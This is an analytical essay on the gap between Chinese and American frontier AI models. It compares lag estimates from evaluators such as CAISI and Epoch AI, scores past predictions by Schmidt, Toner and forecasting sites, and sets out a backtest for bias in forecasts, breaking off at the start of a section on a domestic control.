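| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall, July 2026 | about 6 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
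| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | open-weight and closed models, length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some of these estimates share data or methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, but that range comes from outside data.

Half of these figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones. The two gaps are usually similar because nearly all of the best Chinese models are open-weight. They may differ more if Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, or if an American company publishes a better open model.

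The open-weight figures also apply only to users with enough hardware. Mozilla compared models through online services. In its chart, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. A hospital or ministry with one server would therefore trail by more than the 4.4 months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote the report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

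Kimi K3 led on some tests. The Decoder reports that it came first in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), in which people compare two models' work and choose the one they prefer. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%.

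Moonshot published results for its model Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, while none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and they included little hard mathematics. The results support a claim about coding and office work, but not about general ability.

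The choice of index matters as well. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 converted the scores into lags on two indexes:

| Index | Lag from the nearest American models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

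The first range is just the time between releases. Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after its Opus 4.8. Agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it favours Kimi K3's strengths. Trend lines give longer lags partly because they treat an unusually good release as an exception. If Kimi K3 marks a lasting change in Chinese progress, the trend lines will be slow to show it.

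scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index from early results. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, and the width of that range amounts to three or four months of progress. The lag of about five months is therefore uncertain, but the FrontierMath result also suggests that one to two months is too short. Kimi K3 did worse there than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

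Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they chose, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

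The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

The institutes did not express the lag in months, and they calculated Kimi K3's overall cyber score from the browser test alone. The network test included no defenders, so the one complete attack doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

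Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had shown for a year that China was behind, while many people in Washington still believed it was catching up. She says this is partly because they confuse frontier ability with other things, such as electricity supply or the number of people using Chinese models. With Kimi K3, they also had a real result to cite, though only in some kinds of work.

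### Models that companies hold back

Companies finish models before they release them, so

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

With a measured lag of five months, an American delay of two months and a Chinese delay of half a month, the true lag is six and a half months. If the two delays were equal, the true lag would be the same as the measured lag.

The date when the United States reached a score of about 160 on Epoch AI's index depends on whether one counts internal use, announcement or general release. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 estimates at about 161, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Fable 5, which scores about 160, came out in June.

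An unreleased model doesn't always change the measured lag. Kimi K3's score of 155.5 is well below Mythos Preview's, so counting Mythos Preview doesn't change how long ago American models passed Kimi K3's level. It does widen the score gap and lengthen the wait until China reaches the American frontier. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind American models at its own level.

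scaling01 thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models in July 2026, and that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month to the true lag. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. CAISI compares only publicly released models, and Epoch AI needs enough public test results to calculate a score, so neither would detect them. The American delay is better documented, which makes it more likely that the published lags are too short than too long, but nobody outside the companies can check the Chinese side.

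### An American agency as referee

CAISI answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI is also supposed to help secure American leadership in AI. The Decoder thinks the agency probably has an agenda, and notes that CAISI's May 2026 chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

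But some of CAISI's findings favoured China. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it rated GLM-5.2 only about six months behind, which doesn't suggest that it was set on showing China losing ground. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, less than CAISI's eight. But AISI's estimate covers only hacking and comes from different tests, so the difference isn't good evidence that CAISI is biased.

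An agency that exaggerates China's lag hides forecasts that underestimated China, while inflated test scores make accurate forecasts look like underestimates. Suppose someone had forecast that a Chinese model would match Opus 4.6 in July 2026. By DeepSeek's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in April, so the forecast was three months too late and underestimated China. By CAISI's figures, V4 Pro hadn't matched it. If a Chinese model first did so in October, the forecast would be three months too early.

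### October and November 2026

On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, a record low, down from 9% in May. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

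Less than eight weeks later, the gap was very different on another index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores from 27 November of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or 28% lower, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies had released stronger models since the summer. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added. The change from near-parity in July to an 18-point gap therefore overstates how far the Chinese companies fell behind.

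Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, a projection based on tighter controls on chips and distillation. It also describes the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found as a gap in intelligence, although Barry measured only cyber ability.

The November scores give a rough lower limit on the gap. Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, led the Artificial Analysis index in September with 53 points. Unless later changes to the index lowered Chinese models' scores by six points or more, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still below that level in November, and so more than two months behind.

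## What officials, experts and forecasters predicted about Chinese AI

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Few of the best-known predictions were close to this gap. In 2017 and 2020, prominent Americans warned that China would soon catch up or pull ahead. In 2023 and 2024, one of them and others put China two or three years behind.

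Here a prediction is too high if Chinese AI was weaker or arrived later than predicted, and too low if it was stronger or arrived earlier. Many famous statements get no score because they lack a date or depend on a condition that nobody can check.

### Forecasts that China would overtake

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference that under the plan China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) used the plan's 2025 date in its headline. In his own forecast at the same event, Schmidt assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then catch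 up "extremely quickly". A second report, *Google Exec* (2017), said China would overtake only if America didn't change its mindset.

As a forecast, the plan's timetable overestimated China's progress, since China had neither caught up by 2020 nor taken the lead by 2025. Schmidt's own forecast was more accurate. The United States still led in late 2022, as he expected, though his phrase "extremely quickly" is too vague to score. His record therefore depends on whether one scores the headline or what he said he expected.

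According to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. By contrast, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) reports that some in the military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the Chinese plan.

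Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who invests in Chinese AI companies, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States in developing and deploying AI. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quote the line in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their review of the book. The forecast can't be scored without a date for "soon". If Lee meant within five years, he overestimated China's progress in developing the best models, but he could still have been right about deployment, which is harder to measure.

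The fullest argument came in 2020 from Schmidt and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* they called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in applying AI and said it was on course to overtake the United States in the decade ahead, unless Americans mobilised. Their evidence was what they could count in 2019:

- Tencent's payment service had 900 million users in China, against 22 million for Apple's in the United States.
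- Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a facial recognition contest.
- China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents and trained about three times as many computer scientists.
- It had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and the United States had 116.

Only one item on Allison and Schmidt's much longer list, a reading-comprehension contest, tested anything close to what a language model does. They also wrote that brain power matters more than computing power in AI. That claim holds up poorly now that computing power is the main American advantage. But they expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips for the next decade, and so far it has. They also wrote that they would be wrong if the big advances came from breakthroughs rather than from applying known methods, because the United States would then have the edge.

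The forecast's deadline is 2030, so its outcome is still unknown. Language models also changed what people mean by leading in AI. Someone who reads the essay as a claim about cameras and payments may think it was right when it was written.

Schmidt then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". This is an opinion and can't be scored as a forecast. Borak reports that Schmidt said the same year that China could be a few years away from becoming a world leader in key technologies. That claim is also hard to score, because "could" allows for either outcome and there can be several world leaders. The Washington Examiner's *China is winning the tech war* quotes a firmer prediction from a December 2021 Belfer Center report, that China "will overtake the U.S. in the next decade", but the report covered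 many technologies and its decade runs to 2031.

The same Belfer Center report was written to counter complacency. It says many Americans had thought of China as a country of rote learners who could imitate but not innovate, which is a crude way of discounting a whole country's abilities.

Some specialists thought the alarm had gone too far. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, argued that people exaggerated China's abilities. In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, the economist Carl Frey (2020) made a similar case from history, beginning with the American computer experts who had concluded in 1988 that their country's wide lead over Japan was gone.

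### "Years, not months"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI. They wrote that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". They based their estimate of at least two or three years, "perhaps even more", on conversations with Chinese researchers.

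Their reasons were that Chinese laboratories mostly reworked research from abroad and depended on American chips. Of the Chinese language models they had studied, 17 used Nvidia's chips and three used Chinese ones. They added that censorship made chatbots risky to release and that money was getting scarcer. Baidu had launched its rival to ChatGPT with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and users who later got access found that it made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

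The lag was shorter than they thought, even if all of that was true. A Chinese model first beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. A lag of two or three years would have put that date between March 2025 and March 2026, so the estimate was 10 to 22 months too long.

The lower figure of "two years" was nearly right if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, seven months before releasing it. China took about 21 months from that date. But readers in 2023 would have compared released products, and "at least two or three years" also allows for a gap much longer than two years.

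Ding gave a shorter lag the same month. In an interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said Chinese laboratories had produced equivalents of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about one and a half to two years after its release. He didn't apply this lag to GPT-4, but anyone who added it to GPT-4's release date would have expected a Chinese equivalent between September 2024 and March 2025, four to ten months too late. He had also seen no Chinese paper that used human feedback to train a large language model. He suspected that doing so takes a lot of tacit knowledge, but if it does, Chinese engineers acquired it quickly.

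Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao had published a study describing the best Chinese models as "not far behind" Western ones. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two former CIA employees at Georgetown University, pointed this out to the Senate in December 2023. The three statements may refer to different models, since matching GPT-3 was much easier than matching GPT-4. Still, overlapping authors had said both "not far behind" and "years behind" in the same spring, and a politician could have cited either.

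Toner and her colleagues allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner" and warned that Americans had overestimated rivals before, as in the missile gap. That warning was fair, but American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s, made right after the missile gap, were too low.

Ding hasn't become an alarmist since. In a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he attacked seven assumptions he considered unfounded in a paper by Anthropic. The paper described two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States holds a commanding lead and one in which China is about even with it.

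### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

In May 2024 Schmidt said that the United States was "two or three years probably" ahead of China, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). Epoch AI's estimate of China's lag peaked that month at 14 months, so his figure was ten to 22 months too high even when the gap was widest.

By November, Eric Schmidt had reversed his position. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, Mao and Patel (2024) report that he told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind. He cited Chinese subsidies and electricity, and said that Chinese firms seemed to have gathered enough chips. He said that he and others had known that software leaks but had thought they could hold China back by restricting hardware, and that "it worked for a while".

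He was more careful in a Bloomberg interview about his new book. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying he had been wrong to believe China was two to two and a half years behind. New models from Alibaba and others, he said, had "caught up" or were "very close behind". That second description was reasonable, but the Harvard claim overstated China's position, because no Chinese model led the American frontier then or has since. Because of a few new models, Schmidt had gone from underestimating China to overestimating it in six months, much as the intelligence agencies did after Sputnik.

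He was still impressed in 2025. In an article that DT Next reprinted as *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*, he and Selina Xu contrast the gloom he had found in China in July 2023 with the optimism she found 19 months later.

### What surprised people about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

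CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says that before DeepSeek released R1, the conventional wisdom was that American companies had a decisive advantage, partly because they could afford enormous amounts of computing power. City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025) says that China was generally thought to be years behind, but that by March 2025 most experts its author spoke with thought it was six to nine months behind at most.

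R1's capability surprised people who believed Chinese AI was years behind. A Chinese company had built its own version of a new kind of American model about four months after the first one came out. But it had not taken the lead, and even some who praised R1 thought it had lowered the cost of a given level of ability without surpassing the best models available.

OpenAI estimated its lead accurately. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said that before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek arrived five months later (The Washington Times (2025)). OpenAI hadn't expected a Chinese laboratory to catch up before any American one. Mulligan called this "jarring" for the company and the government.

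I think this is the most informative of the predictions. OpenAI was judging how hard its own method would be to copy, and it got the time about right. Nationality came in only when people asked who would copy it, and they got that wrong. However, this is a single case, and OpenAI knew far more than outsiders about how o1 worked.

Cost was another surprise, and probably the one that mattered most to investors. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so people were wrong to compare it with an American company's whole budget. But if Chinese engineers needed fewer chips than expected, forecasters who had added years for the chip shortage had added too many. The cost advantage didn't last, and in September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than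 DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

A third group did not expect Chinese companies to release their models openly. In the forum discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, one participant said people had expected Chinese AI to look like a secret Manhattan Project and instead got models that anyone could download. That mistake was about what Chinese companies would choose to do, so it isn't evidence of how fast they work.

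The discussion began with a post accusing a community of AI-safety writers of systematically underestimating Chinese AI. It quoted, among others, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, as saying there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that he had been thinking aloud on a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were racing, and that he had since updated his view. Others objected that many of the quotations were about whether Beijing wanted artificial general intelligence, which R1 couldn't settle. The post's author had also searched specifically for bad predictions, so it was unsurprising that they leaned one way.

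In *China-AI forecasts* (February 2024), NathanBarnard thought it "very unlikely" that China could mount a meaningful challenge in the race for transformative AI without political reforms, especially to the rule of law. The forecast gives China lower odds because of its institutions, as Hymans's theory would suggest doing for badly run nuclear programmes. It can't be scored yet, because nobody has reached transformative AI and people disagree about what counts as a meaningful challenge.

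### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasting sites avoid most of these problems because they fix the question in advance and require a numerical answer. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by*, 88 people forecast whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In November 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed the crowd's forecast as 24% and one forecaster's as 4%. The crowd's final forecast was 30%. The Chinese model R1 took third place on 23 January 2025.

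The crowd gave only a 30% chance to something that happened, but such events are common enough that one case proves little. The crowd's Brier score was 0.49, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The forecaster who said 4% scored 0.92.

Users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did better. In *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 136 forecasters put the chance at 83%, and the question resolved as yes in May 2024. In Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (2023), 14 people estimated when a Chinese company would use about a tenth of the computing power that went into GPT-4, which was a low threshold. Their median was 3 July 2024, and it happened by 28 May, about five weeks earlier. They gave a 25% chance to dates before the end of February, which suggests that most of them had made their forecasts months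 ahead.

In March 2025 the site asked 32 forecasters which American companies' models a Chinese model would beat on Chatbot Arena at the end of that month. They gave a 65% chance that it would beat all of Anthropic's models, 26% for all of OpenAI's and 25% for all of Google's. Only the first happened. The average Brier score was 0.08, which is good, but the forecasts looked less than three weeks ahead, so forecasters could rely mostly on the current rankings.

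These five yes-or-no questions were all about whether China would succeed at something. The probabilities add up to 2.3 expected successes, and there were three. The forecasts were therefore slightly low, but the difference is much too small to mean anything.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, erred in the other direction on one point. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese state is devoting almost half of the country's AI computing power to a single national effort and building a guarded research zone at a nuclear power station. In the spring of 2026, Transformer reported that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. A wrong detail in a story about one plausible future counts for less than a wrong forecast, but this one looks like mirror imaging about Beijing's goals. In a later Astral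 Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander described a calmer Chinese strategy of following closely and accepting weaker models for about ten years while catching up in chips.

Several recent forecasts haven't come due:

- At a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Chinese AI leaders put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the likes of OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that one speaker thought even this might be very optimistic. Alibaba's Lin Junyang blamed the shortage of computing power.
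- The think tank CSIS judged in March 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two (Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*). Every estimate of the lag since then has been within that limit, but the limit is generous.
- CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* contains a forecast that closing the loopholes in export controls would open up a lead of "years, not months". Nobody can score it unless Washington closes them.

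The pessimism at Tsinghua suggests that Western prejudice doesn't fully explain the low forecasts. The 2023 estimate of "two or three years" also came from Chinese researchers. China's nuclear ministry had similarly expected the country's hydrogen bomb later than it came.

### What the American government says and measures

In the 1940s the CIA gave President Truman an earliest date and a most probable date for the Soviet bomb. The public intelligence reports on Chinese AI contain less that historians can check. According to The Cipher Brief, the annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. That statement describes China's goal without estimating whether China will reach it, so it can't be judged as a forecast in 2030.

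Classified estimates may well contain dates and probabilities, but outsiders can't score them. The records that made the Soviet case so clear took decades to become public. Analysts inside the agencies could score the estimates now, and they may also know more about models that Chinese companies don't release.

The government has done more to measure current AI capabilities than to forecast them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The agency must also assess how widely other countries adopt foreign AI, where the international competition stands, and whether foreign models contain security flaws or serve foreign influence. Its first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved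 over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Regular tests like these give forecasts a more accurate starting point, but they help with predicting the pace of progress only if someone also records a forecast and compares it with the next test.

In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) proposed a national centre to track rivals' AI through published sources. They accepted that their colleagues' case for an American lead was reasonable, but said that nobody could know how long the lead would last because nobody was tracking it. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts able to follow Chinese science in Chinese, while China employed about 100,000 people to follow foreign science. In 2013, a review commissioned by Congress found that the intelligence agencies mostly ignored rivals' non-military research and relied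 too much on secret sources. Hannas and Chang said that neither problem had improved.

They used to manage this kind of work for the CIA, so they had a professional interest in more of it, but DeepSeek's example supports their argument. The company published its methods and weights, yet R1 still surprised many national security officials. A participant in the forum discussion thought almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before it released V3, a month before R1.

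A centre that reads Chinese papers would also need someone to test the models, because reading more wouldn't be enough. Hannas and Chang treated a model's number of parameters as a rough measure of performance, although Toner and her colleagues had already shown how this misleads. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model of 2021, received enthusiastic coverage in *Forbes* and had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models and was not obviously better. In 1947 the CIA drew the wrong conclusion about Bitterfeld calcium despite having excellent information.

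### The scores

| Date | Who | Prediction or claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China's plan, as Schmidt summed it up | China level by 2020, better by 2025 | too high |
| 2017 | Schmidt's own forecast | American lead lasts five years, then China catches up fast | first half right, second half vague |
| 2017 | Altman | China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | too high, on the public evidence |
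| 2018 | Lee | China will "soon" match or overtake | no date |
| 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | China on course to overtake in a decade | open until 2030 |
| 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | United States keeps its lead in advanced chips for a decade | right so far |
| 2020 | Frey | China won't win | no date |
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues | China at least two or three years behind | too low by 10 to 22 months |
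| June 2023 | Ding | Lag of 18 to 24 months behind GPT-3 | too low by 4 to 10 months if applied to GPT-4 |
| 2023 | dschwarz and will_aldred | 83% for a Chinese frontier laboratory before 2026 | right |
| 2023–24 | Metaculus | A tenth of GPT-4's computing power by July 2024 | about right, five weeks late |
| February 2024 | NathanBarnard | Meaningful Chinese challenge very unlikely | too vague |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | United States two or three years ahead | too low by 10 to 22 months |
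| about August 2024 | OpenAI | Four to six months ahead of all competitors | right |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | United States falling behind China | too high |
| 2024–25 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 30% for a Chinese model in the top three | too low, weakly |
| March 2025 | Metaculus | Three forecasts about Chatbot Arena | about right |
| March 2025 | CSIS | No American lead beyond a year or two | right so far |
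| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Chinese state pools computing power by mid-2026 | too high |
| 2026 | Speakers at Tsinghua | Under 20% for overtaking in three to five years | open |

The low estimates of 2023 and 2024 were mostly estimates of China's lag behind American models, so they used a Western timeline. The high ones were based on China's own plan, counts of patents and graduates, or ideas about what Beijing wanted. That is what one would expect if Western timelines make forecasts too low, but the low estimates all date from the two years after ChatGPT, when American companies had just leapt ahead, and people might have rated China low by any method. OpenAI's estimate was also of a lag behind an American model, and it was right.

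Most of the low estimates were also wrong about how capable Chinese AI already was, including those by Toner and her colleagues and by Schmidt in May 2024. In 2023 this mistake was hard to avoid, because Baidu had given few people access to its chatbot and the makers of WuDao 2.0 hadn't given the public a way to test it. The mistake should be rarer now, because anyone can download a leading Chinese model on the day of its release.

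Eight forecasts in the table count as errors, four too high and four too low. This even split doesn't rule out a bias. If 70% of all wrong forecasts about Chinese AI were underestimates, a sample of eight independent ones would still include four or fewer underestimates about one time in five. These eight also aren't independent, because Ding contributed to two of the low estimates, and Schmidt was the source of one low claim and two of the high ones.

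Most of these forecasts are included because a newspaper or critic drew attention to them, or because they later embarrassed the forecaster, so they are not a random sample. An analyst who wrote "about eight months" in 2023 and attracted little notice would probably not have made the list.

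## How to test whether the assumption biases AI forecasts

Five tests could help show whether forecasters are biased in one direction, which counting well-known forecasts about Chinese AI can't do. Anyone can run one of them, a backtest, with public data. The other four require forecasters to answer particular questions or keep particular records.

### A backtest on Epoch AI's scores

A backtest applies a forecasting rule to past dates, using only what had happened by then, and compares its predictions with what came next. The simplest fixed-lag rule predicts that when an American model sets a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a Chinese model will match it after the average wait so far. The wait runs from the American model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that scores no more than one point lower. The test includes only American models that beat the previous record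 by at least one point, because including smaller gains would count nearly the same level more than once.

When OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, China had already matched four earlier models. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 data, it took 451 days to match GPT-4, 163 for GPT-4 Turbo, 129 for GPT-4o and 91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average is 208.5 days, so the rule predicts a match with o1 in mid-July 2025. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on 28 May, a month and a half earlier than the rule predicts.

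A second rule adds a national discount, on the assumption that China needs 1.5 times as long as the United States for the latest stage. It lengthens the wait by half the time since the previous American record. That record came 96 days before o1, so the rule adds 48 days.

| American model | Released | First Chinese match | Predicted date | Actual date | Signed error in months | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
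| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 13 Jul 2025 | 28 May 2025 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 10 Oct 2025 | 25 Jul 2025 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 26 Oct 2025 | 6 Nov 2025 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Jan 2026 | 31 Mar 2026 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 18 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
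| Average | | | | | +0.3 | +1.8 |

Across these five models, the plain rule's forecasts have almost no average bias, while the discounted rule's forecasts are nearly two months too late on average. But the discount improved the forecasts for o3 and GPT-5, because the waits had grown longer by then, so adding it in mid-2025 would have been right.

A discount also causes larger errors the further ahead one forecasts. A forecaster in December 2024 who knew all the later American release dates and applied the discount to every stage up to Gemini 3 Pro would have put the date for that level eight months too late. Without the discount, the error would have been less than one month.

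The near-zero average is fragile, though, because its sign depends on how much weight the rule gives to one early wait, GPT-4's 451 days. If the backtest begins one model earlier, with o1-mini in September 2024, that is the only wait completed by then. The rule then predicts a match in December 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 arrived in January 2025, 10.5 months earlier. Including this case raises the average error from +0.3 to +2.0 months. If the rule instead uses the median of past waits, which GPT-4's long wait hardly affects, the average error for the five models in the table becomes −1.4 months, and the rule overestimates China.

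The definition of a match affects the average error less than one might expect. Kimi K2 Thinking only just counts as matching o3, clearing the one-point threshold by 0.05 points. If the Chinese model must instead score at least as high as the American one, the average error is +0.9 months. This stricter definition lengthens the waits being predicted, but it also lengthens the past waits used to predict them, so much of the change cancels out. scaling01 notes that lags can also be measured from the nearest model above or below the follower's level, or between smooth trend lines. A careful tester would try all of these and trust the sign of the average error only if it stayed the same.

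Another problem is that Epoch AI has revised the scores in its index. In an earlier edition, DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, in May 2024. In the September 2026 edition, DeepSeek-V2 scores just below GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 is the first to match it, in June 2024. Forecasters in 2024 had neither set of scores, so the backtest gives its hypothetical forecaster slightly better information than a real one would have had.

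Levels that China hasn't reached yet are the easiest to mishandle. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, had no Chinese match when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, and the rule had predicted one for 2 September. Leaving the model out until a match appears would bias the results, because unmatched levels tend to be those with the longest waits, where the rule has overestimated China. A tester should keep such cases and, once the predicted date has passed, record the prediction as too early by at least the number of months since that date.

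SPAR (2026) has already collected outcomes for this test, but no forecasts to score against them. Its dashboard covers 447 models and counts the days from each American advance to the Chinese match. It found that the gap between the countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that companies report benchmark scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers get, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If that holds, a backtest using companies' own scores would date both countries' milestones too early. Independent scores are safer, since a real difference between the two countries' companies could have gone undetected.

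As with any test on known outcomes, people can also adjust the backtest's rule until it works. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes the same problem with automated forecasters, reporting that most claims that they equal the best humans come from backtests on questions that had already resolved, and that nobody has reliably reproduced those results on live questions. Publishing the rule now and scoring it on models that don't exist yet would prevent this. Even then, the result would only be about the rule, and finding out whether analysts actually apply a discount, and how large it is, would require evidence from the analysts themselves.

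### A domestic control

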